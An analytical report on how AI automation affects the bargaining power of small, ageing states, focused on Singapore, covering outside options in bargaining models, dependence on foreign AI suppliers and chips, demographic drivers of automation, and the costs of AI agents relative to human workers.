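# How AI Automation Changes the Bargaining Power of Small States

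## Small states, bargaining power and the AI supply chain

Singapore has about 6.2 million people, and its population is ageing fast. Its government plans to use artificial intelligence for some of the work it will lack people to do. American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems, and their home governments can restrict who abroad may use them. Automation therefore strengthens the bargaining power of a country like Singapore by letting it produce more with a small workforce, but weakens that power by making a growing share of production depend on suppliers the country does not control.

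Singapore's workforce is not shrinking yet. The Singapore Department of Statistics counted 2.63 million residents aged 20 to 64 in 2026, almost the same as a year earlier, while the number aged 65 and over rose by 4.5%. *Singapore now a super-aged society* (Wong, 2026) reported that people of working age fell from 64.3% of citizens in 2016 to 59.3% in 2026. In *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) told Parliament that fertility fell to 0.87 children per woman in 2025, and that without new measures the number of citizens will start to decline by the early 2040s. If fertility stays at that level, by Gan's rough arithmetic, 100 residents today will have 44 children and 19 grandchildren. Foreign workers fill part of the gap, but the government wants citizens to remain the majority of the population, and they already make up only 59% of it.

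In his 2026 Budget speech, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong named ageing and a tight labour market among the constraints that AI could help Singapore overcome (Singapore Budget, *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*). He said Singapore's advantage lies in deploying AI well and quickly, not in building the largest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The committees of the Economic Strategy Review, which the government launched in 2025 to rethink its economic plans, came to the same view in June 2026, noting that Singapore has neither the talent base nor the market of the United States or China.

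The plan assumes that somebody else will build the models and keep selling them. According to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026), Tiong, an opposition member of parliament, objected in May 2026 that the Economic Strategy Review treats frontier models as a given input when Singapore has to secure access to them. The review's final text does recommend that the government reassess "digital dependencies" along with food supplies and logistics nodes, but that recommendation does not mention AI models.

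### What makes a state small

Small states are most commonly defined by population. The Forum of Small States, a coalition at the United Nations, uses a rough limit of about 10 million people, which includes Singapore, Switzerland and Estonia. Rwanda has about 14 million people but launched the *AI Playbook for Small States* with Singapore, as the researcher Pong Soon Wu notes in *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

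Software companies care about revenue, so the size of a country's market often matters more to them than its population. Switzerland has fewer people than Rwanda but an economy more than fifty times as large. Even a rich market, though, can be small compared with the other party. Pong's examples in the RSIS commentary include the blockade of wealthy Qatar by Arab states in 2017, China's row with Lithuania in 2022, and Ireland's failure to block the European Union's rulings on its tax arrangements with Apple.

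In bargaining, a state's size is best judged relative to the country it is dealing with. A small state is one whose population and market are too small to set the terms on which it deals with larger countries. By this definition, the Netherlands (18 million people) is small when it deals with the United States or China, but not when it deals with Luxembourg. Taiwan (23 million) is also small when it deals with the United States or China, although both it and the Netherlands exceed the Forum's limit.

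A middle power ranks below the United States and China in AI but has real economic or diplomatic weight. Japan, France and Canada are the usual examples, though scholars of international relations disagree about where the category ends. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) define the term more narrowly for AI, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some control over how companies deploy models there. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though probably with less than the 10²⁶ computing operations that define a frontier model in Californian law.

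Size plays almost no part in that definition. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya and Nigeria in their sample because both are drafting demanding rules, and a small state could also be an "AI middle power". The older sense of "middle power", based on a country's weight, is more useful here because writing rules does not by itself make a supplier need a customer. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, seems to use the term in that older sense. In The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026), he counts the ten-odd countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, taken together, among the middle powers and calls Singapore a small city.

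Singapore is both small and ageing, but not every state with one of these properties has the other. Japan is ageing but large, with about 123 million people, close to 30% of whom are 65 or older. Rwanda has a small market and a very young population, with a median age of around 20. In a negotiation, ageing raises the value of automated labour, which is work done by AI systems or robots that people would otherwise be paid to do, while smallness reduces what others lose if the deal falls through. Japan may need the labour as badly as Singapore does, but a supplier that shuts Japan out loses access to one of the largest markets in the world.

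### Bargaining power and outside options

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms in a negotiation. It depends largely on what each side can still get if they reach no deal, which economists call its outside option. A job applicant with a second offer, for example, can ask for more pay than an equally good applicant without one.

Albert Hirschman applied the idea to trade between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's commerce with its neighbours in south-eastern Europe. He argued that both sides gain from trade and that this gain is the source of power, because a country that can stop the trade can threaten to take the gain away. The threat is stronger the more the other country gains, the longer and more painful its adjustment would be, and the more influential the domestic groups that depend on the trade. In 1938 Germany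 accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for under 2% of Germany's.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye built on this in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They argued that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one has the power. They also distinguished sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before a country has changed its policies, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has turned to its alternatives. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their oil, so a price rise hurts both, but one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost and the other, which has no wells, is more vulnerable. If a Singaporean bank's AI customer service went down for a week, the disruption would show the bank's sensitivity. Its vulnerability would depend on whether it could then move to another model that does the work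 nearly as well.

John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, from 1950, puts the outside option into a formula. In the simplest version the two sides are equally good at bargaining and neither minds risk. Each side then gets its outside option plus half of what remains:

*state's payoff* = *a* + (*V* − *a* − *b*) / 2

*V* is the total value of the deal, *a* is the state's outside option and *b* is the supplier's.

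Suppose a year's access to a foreign AI service is worth 100. Without it, the state's firms would fall back on older software and more staff, which is worth 20 to them, and the supplier would make 5 by selling the same computing capacity to someone else. The deal therefore adds 75 to what the two could get separately. If they split that gain equally, the state receives 20 + 37.5 = 57.5 and the supplier receives 5 + 37.5 = 42.5. A cut-off would return the state to 20, a loss of 37.5.

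Now automation doubles the value of the deal to 200 while both outside options stay the same, which leaves 175 to split. The state gets 107.5 and would lose 87.5 if it were cut off, so it is richer but more exposed. The loss also rises from 65% to 81% of the state's payoff.

| Case | Value of the deal | State's outside option | State gets | State loses in a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 20 | 57.5 | 37.5 |
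| After, same fallback | 200 | 20 | 107.5 | 87.5 |
| After, fallback keeps pace | 200 | 120 | 157.5 | 37.5 |
| After, fallback decays | 200 | 10 | 102.5 | 92.5 |

The supplier's outside option is 5 in every row. The state's possible loss is always half of *V* − *a* − *b*, so each extra unit of value adds half a unit to what the state gets and half a unit to what it could lose. If the value rises from 100 to 200, the state would have to raise its fallback from 20 to 120 to keep its possible loss the same. The last row shows the case in which firms let go of the people who used to do the work and the old way of doing it deteriorates.

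Because the gains are split equally, the supplier loses exactly as much as the state in each of these cases. The inequality between a state like Singapore and a large American developer comes from size. If the supplier has a hundred customers like this state, it collects 9,250 from them, and losing one reduces that by 87.5, or less than 1%. The same 87.5 is most of what the state had. This gap probably also affects the terms of the deal, well before any cutoff. Nash's full theory uses utilities, which measure how much each side cares about an outcome, and a party that fears ruin settles for less than one that can easily absorb a failed deal. The equal split therefore probably overstates what the state would get.

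The formula also leaves out the producer state, the country that hosts the developers and can restrict access to their models. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, a commentary from the Singaporean university SUTD, recounts how Anthropic, an American developer, suspended two of its models in June 2026 to obey a directive from the US government. Anthropic lost the sales, and a government that gives such an order does not weigh those losses as a company would.

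Competition among suppliers protects a state much better against high prices than against political cutoffs. Suppose a second American developer offers a nearly identical service that would leave the state with 180 of the 200. The state's outside option is now 180, only 15 remains to split, and the state gets 187.5. If one developer withdraws, the state falls back to 180 and loses only 7.5. But one order from Washington can remove both developers, so the second no longer serves as a fallback. The state then falls to 20, a loss of 167.5, which is almost twice what it risked with a single supplier.

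In July 2026 Tiong asked in Parliament how Singapore's government would secure frontier access against further American restrictions. MDDI (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, answered that frontier models help with specific uses such as advanced research and cybersecurity, that these uses are a small proportion of demand, and that capable models are already available for most other purposes. In terms of the formula, the ministry is in effect claiming that Singapore's outside option, *a*, is close to *V* for most of the economy. This is plausible for bookkeeping or customer service, though the ministry gave no figures. It also matters which of these models would stay available. If they come from the same few American companies, they are in the same position as the second developer in the last example.

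### The layers of the AI supply chain

An AI service depends on a long chain of suppliers, known in the field as the stack. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) divides the stack into many layers, from minerals and energy through networks and data to models and applications. Four layers are enough to show where a small state stands: chips, data centres, models and applications.

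Large models need specialised chips. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones with lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make. These steps are chokepoints because few companies can perform them and others cannot quickly take their place. Singapore accounts for 10% of global chip output and 20% of the production of chip-making equipment, according to figures Lawrence Wong gave in The Online Citizen, but it does not make the leading AI processors.

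Compute consists of chips, the data centres that house them and the power they use. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables, according to Pong's count for RSIS, but hosting data centres does not by itself give a country control over what goes into them. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States announced a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Singapore and four other countries. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) adds that companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. Data centres in Singapore can now face different American rules depending on who owns them.

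The next layer is the model. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, on huge amounts of text and other data. Training takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips, and Schwab and colleagues note that most of the strongest general-purpose models come from the United States and China. Running the finished model, called inference, uses compute every time, so a country that never trains a model still needs plenty of chips to run one within its borders.

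How much access a government can later withdraw depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on servers operated by the developer or a cloud company, and customers use it over the internet without ever holding a copy. The developer can close an account or block a whole country within hours. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Nobody can recall a copy already stored on a disk in Singapore. That copy does not improve, however, and the developer may decline to publish the next version. Running it also takes chips, so a state that no longer depends on others for the model may still depend on them for hardware.

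Applications fit a model to a particular job, such as answering a clinic's customers or planning lorry routes for container hauliers. Singapore wants to lead in this layer. More than 70 companies have set up AI centres of excellence there, according to the Economic Strategy Review, and the government has chosen advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and logistics for its national AI missions. A small, well-run state can offer the good data, regulators who allow trials, and demanding customers close by that the application layer needs. But applications stop working if any other layer of the supply chain does.

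Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control every layer of the AI supply chain. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. They class Singapore as a layer specialist, strong in human and institutional capacity but heavily dependent on others for essentials. Singapore's position is weaker than Taiwan's because a foreign company can find skilled staff and good regulators elsewhere, at some cost, but cannot currently replace TSMC.

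### Equaliser or new dependence

One view is that AI makes states more equal. Population has always limited how much a country can produce, research and defend, and if machines do more of the work, a city of six million can run services and industries that used to require a much larger country. Being small may even help. Lawrence Wong expects Singapore to deploy AI faster and more coherently than many larger countries. Pong goes further in the RSIS commentary, arguing that small states gain bargaining power when they embed themselves in the AI industry's infrastructure, capital and talent, because coercing them becomes more damaging to everyone who relies on them. The evidence is mostly investment in Singapore, with more than US$850 million from Google and a further S$12 billion from Amazon's cloud business by 2028.

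Those sums show that the companies find Singapore useful, but not that they need it. The November chip rule is a fair test of Singapore's bargaining power. Its place in the industry did not keep it off the rule's list of countries, and the exemption covers American companies on the island but not Singaporean ones. Larger countries can buy the same models, so the models can make small states more equal to large ones only if small states gain more from them.

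The opposing view is that AI deepens dependence. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption AI brings but get few of its gains, and that their position is getting worse. Pong quotes a developer in the region who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

Singapore has depended on other countries since independence, but dependence on foreign AI is harder to manage than dependence on foreign fuel. Singapore imports almost all the fuel for its electricity. To reduce that vulnerability, the government built a terminal for liquefied gas, which lets it buy from Qatar, Australia, Mozambique and the United States as well as from its neighbours. When a war in the Middle East disrupted the Qatari supply in 2026, the state gas company bought replacements elsewhere. A country can store fuel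 and buy it from a dozen sellers, but it cannot store a hosted model, and the best models come from two countries.

The two views are partly compatible, since a state can become richer and more exposed in the same year, as the example with 107.5 and 87.5 shows. They disagree about how good a small state's outside option will be. If models that nobody can withdraw stay close behind the best ones, and small states have the chips to run them, the outside option improves as automation becomes more valuable, and the optimists are mostly right. If the gap between those models and the best ones stays wide, or if firms dismantle their old ways of working before substitutes arrive, each gain from automation also strengthens the producer state's threat.

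## How automated labour relaxes the limit of a small or ageing workforce

The view that AI makes states more equal rests on the claims that a state's population limits how much it can produce and how many different things it can do, that AI can now do some of the work a state lacks people for, and that a small, well-run state can put that work to use faster than a large one.

Population limits output because output is the number of workers times what each produces. Singapore's supply of new workers is falling. Residents had about 27,500 babies in 2025, the fewest on record, Gan told Parliament, and one citizen in five is now 65 or older, up from one in eight in 2015. So far the country has compensated through immigration. It had 1.91 million non-residents in June 2025, according to the Strategy Group's *Population in Brief 2025* (2025), and the government expects to admit about 40,000 permanent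 residents a year for the next five years, well above the number of births. Other rich countries are ageing too. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cites United Nations projections that its members will have 52 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age by 2060, almost three times the ratio in 1980.

A small workforce also limits the range of specialists a state can employ, though less obviously. Many public jobs require the same number of people whatever the size of the country. A state of six million needs bank supervisors, vaccine regulators, air-traffic controllers and trade lawyers just as a state of sixty million does, but has a tenth as many people to recruit from.

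### Why ageing countries automate more

The best evidence that a shortage of workers leads to more machines comes from industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, start from a simple rule. A firm gives a task to a machine when

*W* / *A* > *P*

where *W* is the wage of the worker who does the task, *A* is how much that worker produces compared with the machine, and *P* is the cost of renting the machine. Suppose a welder costs $200 a day and does twice as much as a robot. The robot is worth renting only below $100 a day. If younger welders become scarce and the wage rises to $260, a robot at $120 now pays, although the technology has not changed. In the model, ageing has this effect because middle-aged and younger people do most of the manual work in factories, and older people mostly move to other tasks.

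Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the link between ageing and robot adoption using country data from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany 17.1 and the United States 8.4. They estimate that the gap between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the United States had had Germany's demographics.

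Ageing and robot use could be correlated because robots affect ageing, for instance by changing who migrates where. But predicting each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots cannot have influenced, gives a very similar result. The study also found that ageing did not increase the use of computers or ordinary machine tools, which help workers without replacing them. The effect comes from the age mix, not from population size or slower population growth. Singapore has this motive to automate because its population is old, while Rwanda, which is small and young, does not.

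Immigration weakens the motive to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research showing that American farms mechanised their harvests after the government shut out Mexican seasonal workers, and that factories automated more in American cities where fewer low-skilled immigrants arrived. Singapore has admitted such workers in large numbers. By Gan's figures, the number of construction permit holders there grew by 36% in five years, so its builders have had less reason to buy machines than builders in an ageing country with closed borders. The government counters this with levies and quotas on foreign workers, which raise *W*.

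The newest research is mixed on whether generative AI behaves more like robots or like computers. Nguyen (2026), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, used surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries from 2022 to 2025. Nguyen used a language model to classify the firms' own descriptions of how they had changed their production, and identified 1,656 that had adopted AI, automation or robots. Firms in countries with an old-age dependency ratio 10 points higher were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted these technologies, an increase of roughly 30% relative to the overall adoption rate of 1.9%.

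The pattern held for the 221 firms that mentioned AI explicitly, and services firms were more likely than manufacturers to mention it. But this group is small, most of the surveys predate AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and the estimates for rich economies, which include Singapore's peers, are imprecise.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025 and found that AI adoption was highest where workers aged 25 to 49 predominate. Industries with larger shares of workers under 25 or over 50 adopted less, although the difference was smaller in industries whose work is well suited to AI. André and Schief, in a paper for the OECD, found a similar pattern in how much of each worker's job AI could affect, with a peak in the middle of the age range.

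These results are compatible because Nguyen's ratio includes retired people, who raise the demand for labour without supplying any, while Cette and colleagues study people still at work, who have to learn the new tools. Ageing probably gives firms a stronger reason to automate but makes the new tools harder for their workforce to learn. Governments can influence which effect is stronger. In the European data, firms that invested in training and good organisation adopted more of these tools, and strict rules on hiring and firing held adoption back in industries with high staff turnover.

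Firms that adopt AI seem to use it more to fill staffing gaps than to cut staff. Cyprus Mail's *Can AI fill Cyprus worker gap* (2026) reported Korean survey results in which over a quarter of the smaller companies that had struggled to recruit said generative AI was helping them cope. Of the firms using AI, 95.5% had not reduced the size of the team or department concerned. The article also cites a study of more than 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Nguyen reviews estimates that ageing lowers annual growth by a few tenths of a percentage point. If the reduction is 0.3 points, a 4% gain would offset about 13 years of ageing, if every firm adopted AI and got the average result.

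### What automating a fifth of the work would do

Suppose AI takes over 20% of an economy's tasks, measured by the hours people spend on them. The same people can then spend all their working hours on the remaining 80% and produce 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much. If the workforce shrinks by 10% in the meantime, output still rises by 12.5% (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125).

If the workforce shrinks by a share *s* and AI takes over a share *a* of tasks, output is multiplied by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *a*), so it stays level when *a* equals *s*. An economy that loses a tenth of its workers needs AI to take over only a tenth of its tasks to keep output level, which is why the argument appeals to ageing countries.

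The country still has to pay for the AI. If the bill came to 5% of output, the gain would fall from 12.5% to about 7%, and a bill of 11% would leave almost no gain. How close to that point suppliers can raise the price depends on how many of them compete.

The calculation also assumes that all workers displaced by AI can do any of the remaining work. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so that extra office work cannot make up for missing nurses. Out of 100 workers, 20 do the tasks that AI will take over and 80 do the rest. After the workforce shrinks by a tenth, the two groups number 18 and 72. Output then depends on how many of the 18 move to the remaining tasks. The last column also assumes that ageing increases the need for care, which requires five more workers.

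| Of the 18 people AI replaces, how many move | People on the remaining tasks | Output (before = 100) | Output if care needs 5 more workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 112.5 | 105.9 |
| Half | 81 | 101.3 | 95.3 |
| None | 72 | 90 | 84.7 |

If none of the displaced workers move into the remaining work, the economy shrinks exactly as it would have without AI. To keep output level, 44% of them have to move, or 72% if care needs also rise.

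### The work that is left

Economists call the tasks that limit total output bottlenecks or weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a theory of growth on them in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set σ well below 1, so every task is essential. Even if AI performed all but one task in unlimited quantity, the remaining task would keep output finite.

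The theory gives a rough formula for the most that automation can achieve when the remaining tasks stay as they are. If machines perform tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and perform them without limit and for free, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. With σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make Americans about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two* (2026) reports an illustration by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. The formula gives that figure with σ = 0.2. With σ = 0.5, the same change would double output. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI. The formula also assumes that the replaced office workers stay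 idle. If they retrain as nurses and electricians, the gain is larger.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts largely to these bottlenecks. Many developers expect AI to take over the remaining tasks soon. Jones and Tonetti agree that this would be dramatic, because in their model automation speeds up research, which speeds up automation, and growth explodes once the last bottleneck is gone. If AI only continues the pattern of the past 70 years, American growth reaches about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060.

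Small open economies can avoid some bottlenecks that would hold back a closed one. Singapore can import its furniture and rice, paying with whatever its automated industries sell. The remaining bottlenecks are tasks that must be done on the spot, such as lifting a patient, cooking for a toddler, repairing a lift or pouring concrete. An ageing population needs more hands-on care every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* works out how such physical tasks can keep people in demand even with very capable AI. Moravec's paradox is the observation that chess is easier to automate than walking. If computing power is finite, human work can persist because automating a physical task would take too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, human work persists only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of it.

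Migrant domestic workers and construction workers make up almost half of Singapore's foreign workforce, according to Gan, while holders of the two main passes for skilled staff make up less than a quarter. Software that drafts contracts could reduce the need for skilled staff, but it does little for a family that employs a domestic worker to look after a grandparent. An economy could therefore automate much of its office work and still rely on neighbouring countries for carers and builders.

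Robots would change this, but they have come further in places built for them than in homes. A factory can fix the position of every part, while a carer works in a different flat every day, around a frail person. Singapore's 2026 update of its national AI strategy describes AI that acts in the physical world as "still nascent". In February the government helped launch a centre for AI in the built environment, which is to develop robots to address labour shortages in construction and building maintenance. These plans have not yet produced results.

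Bottlenecks also raise the pay of the people who work in them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. In an ageing state, the same effect may make care take a growing share of the budget even as everything produced on a computer gets cheaper.

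### The price of an agent's work

Whether AI is worth using for a job today depends on its price and on how often its work is good enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, including floor plans, product models, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compared each result with a paid professional's work. In October 2025 the best agent did at least as well on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that an earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test.

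The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in all, by the figures in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or $600 each. Professionals took 28.9 hours on average, so they earned about $21 an hour. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. An employer who tries the AI first and hires a person when it fails saves money if

*c* + *k* < *p* × *w*

where *c* is the AI's bill, *k* is the cost of checking its work, *p* is the chance that the work is acceptable and *w* is what a person would charge. At freelance rates, *p* × *w* is 0.158 × $600, or about $95. If the AI uses its whole budget of $150, trying it on every project loses money even before anyone has checked the results.

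If salaried professionals who cost $40 an hour do the same work, a project costs $1,156, *p* × *w* rises to $183, and using the AI saves money as long as checking costs less than $33, which buys less than an hour of somebody's time. This is another example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's rule that a machine can be less reliable when the worker costs more. Countries with high wages and few workers should therefore be among the first where AI is worth using.

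Employers can choose which projects to give AI, and on some kinds of work it is already much cheaper than a person. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on well-specified programming tasks in September. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 runs for $75, or $1.29 per solved run. A programmer paid $40 an hour would have to finish in under two minutes to match that cost.

Messy office work falls between these cases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark in which the model has to search thousands of disorganised files and write something for people who want different things. In June the leading model met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. *Claude Opus 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that July's new leader cost $17.79 per task, 20% less than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis also tested models on questions about long professional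 documents, and in September the best model got every point right 33.2% of the time. A report that gets nine points out of ten right fails by these measures, but it can still save hours if somebody can find the mistake.

Finding faulty work takes skill. One AI model in the Remote Labor Index delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the design itself was a crude block. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace human judges, but it rated the newest agents two to three times too highly. Checking (*k*) therefore mostly takes the time of experienced staff. That could favour an older workforce, which has more of them, but it also means that the scarcest people spend their days checking.

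Headline comparisons between AI and human workers tend to leave out part of the time and cost of using AI. When OpenAI reported in 2025 that models did professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, it counted only computing time and usage fees, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that benchmark tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job. However, benchmark results go out of date quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in under a year, and developers have released stronger models since July.

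### What Singapore is doing, and what it has measured

Singapore's government has decided to press ahead with automation and manage the consequences. The Economic Strategy Review expects AI to let firms produce more with fewer workers, so growth will create fewer jobs than it used to. It advises against slowing automation to protect existing jobs. A country whose workforce isn't growing can manage with fewer new jobs, but people who lose their jobs have to be able to do the work that remains. In the ten years before 2026, the number of Singaporeans in professional, managerial and technical jobs, which are mostly done on a screen, rose by 308,000, according to Gan. The Review expects jobs in early childhood education, allied health and social services to hold up better, and it wants to raise their pay and quality. It also proposes "career bridges", which are planned routes from threatened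 occupations into others. These measures are meant to raise the number of people who move, as described in the table above.

Singapore directs most of its AI funding and attention to sectors that are already central to its economy. The sectors covered by its four national AI Missions produced about 40% of GDP in 2025, according to the government's strategy update. The healthcare Mission is the most directly relevant to ageing, and its plans mainly concern information: help with diagnoses, better use of hospital resources and personal advice to patients. Construction and home care have no Mission.

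Whether a small state can absorb AI quickly depends on its ordinary firms. Nguyen found that large firms account for most of the link between ageing and automation, probably because they can spread the fixed cost over more output. Small firms can't do this as easily, and the Economic Strategy Review acknowledges that many of Singapore's also lack data and skills and find the support schemes hard to navigate. The government is trying to cover some of the fixed cost for them. It plans to help 10,000 smaller enterprises put AI into daily operation over three years. A centre for AI in manufacturing develops shared models, for instance to predict when a machine will need repair, so that each factory does not have to build its own. Under the Singapore Budget, firms can deduct 400% of their AI spending from taxable income in the tax years 2027 and 2028, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. At the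 corporate tax rate of 17%, a profitable firm gets back 68 cents of each dollar, which cuts *c* by about two-thirds.

It is too early to say how well this works. The strategy update gives the numbers of companies, users and programmes, and cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey which found that most businesses are still experimenting. Its chapters on industry and government give no figure for the effect of AI on national productivity or employment. Many of the available figures are forecasts, often by people with a stake in the result.

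| Figure | Measured or forecast | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity 4% higher in European firms that adopted AI | Measured | A study of 12,000 firms, cited by Cyprus Mail |
| 95.5% of Korean firms using AI did not shrink the teams concerned | Measured, by survey | Korean survey, cited by Cyprus Mail |
| AI adds between 0.1 and 2.5 points a year to productivity growth | Forecasts | Low end: the economist Daron Acemoglu. High end: McKinsey, which sells advice on AI. Both cited by Cette and colleagues |
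| American growth of about 2.5% a year by 2075 | Forecast | Jones and Tonetti, academic research at Stanford |
| Over S$150,000 saved a year per product by AI inspection at a Singaporean manufacturer | Forecast from early trials | The government-backed manufacturing centre and the firm, in the Singapore government's update |
| Growth brings fewer jobs than before | Forecast | The Economic Strategy Review, whose committees the government set up |

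Large effects appear only in forecasts. The measured effects are modest and come from firms that chose to adopt AI, mostly before AI agents could do much.

### A ministry with few staff

Governments of small states may gain more from AI than their firms do, because much public work needs a minimum number of staff however small the country is. If a subject takes at least four people to follow the negotiations, read the drafts and write the briefs, a ministry with 60 policy officers can cover 15 subjects. If AI does enough of the reading and drafting for three people to manage, the ministry can cover 20. A ministry with 6,000 officers already covers every subject, so AI would only save it money.

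Singapore has gone further than most governments in trying this. By the strategy update's count, over 73,000 public officers use Pair, an AI assistant built for the public service, every month. Officers have built more than 31,000 bots of their own for tasks such as personnel, budgeting and procurement. Some agencies report what they gained:

- The Urban Redevelopment Authority halved the time it takes to draft the technical conditions for sales of government land.
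- The Land Transport Authority cut its reports on the security weaknesses of a computer system from two weeks to one day.
- The company regulator, ACRA, more than doubled its oversight capacity with a tool that scans financial statements for possible disclosure problems.

The last case is the most relevant for a small state, because a regulator that can examine twice as many companies can do something it could not do before. The other cases mainly save time, and the amount saved depends on the rest of the process. If drafting makes up 40% of the work on a land sale, halving the drafting reduces the total by 20%, but the lawyers and officials who approve the draft have as much work as before.

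All three tools came out of a programme for trial projects, and the agencies assessed the results themselves. ACRA's team described the main difficulty as the unpredictability of generative AI, which meant the team had to judge the tool on consistency and compliance with the rules as well as accuracy. The government now requires every officer to take a course in AI and sets stricter expectations for oversight where the risks are higher. Oversight is harder for a ministry of 60, where only one person may know enough about a fisheries treaty to catch the AI's mistakes. If the ministry stops training successors because the AI drafts so well, nobody will be able to check its work when that person retires.

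## Who keeps the gains when every country can buy the same labour

Every other ministry can also buy the software that lets a ministry of 60 cover 20 subjects instead of 15. A state's absolute gain from AI is how much better off it becomes, and its relative gain is how its position changes against other countries. Bargaining power depends mostly on relative gain, because a supplier or rival government compares what Singapore offers with what it can get elsewhere.

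If AI makes workers everywhere 1.25 times as productive, a state with 10% fewer workers than its rival still produces 10% less, just as it would if neither had AI.

### When population stops mattering

To catch up, a country needs AI that adds workers, and not only AI that speeds up the workers it has. In the simplest version, AI workers and people are interchangeable, and a country can hire as many AI workers as it likes at a fixed price. Output *Y* then depends on capital *K* (buildings, machines and equipment) and on the total workforce *N*, people and AI together:

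*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *N*^(2/3)

A country keeps hiring AI workers until one more would add less than it costs. With this formula, every country stops at the same number of workers per unit of capital, whatever its population. If an AI worker costs 0.46 units of output, that number is three.

| Country | Capital | People | Income without AI | AI workers hired | Income with AI, after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
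| Comparison country | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 116 |
| 10% fewer people | 100 | 90 | 93 | 210 | 111 |
| Half the capital | 50 | 100 | 79 | 50 | 81 |

Without AI, a country with 10% fewer people than an otherwise identical one has 7% less income. With AI, it has 4% less, which is what it pays for ten extra AI workers. A country with half the capital has 21% less income without AI and 30% less with it. AI raises that country's income by barely 2%, because it has so little equipment for the new workers to use.

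The table holds each country's capital fixed, but investors move money to where it earns most. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models robots that work alongside ordinary capital. In the model, rich countries have more of both, so they attract investment "uphill" from poorer ones, whose output falls for a while. The paper also finds that the fall may be permanent for countries with many unskilled workers, if robots replace only those workers.

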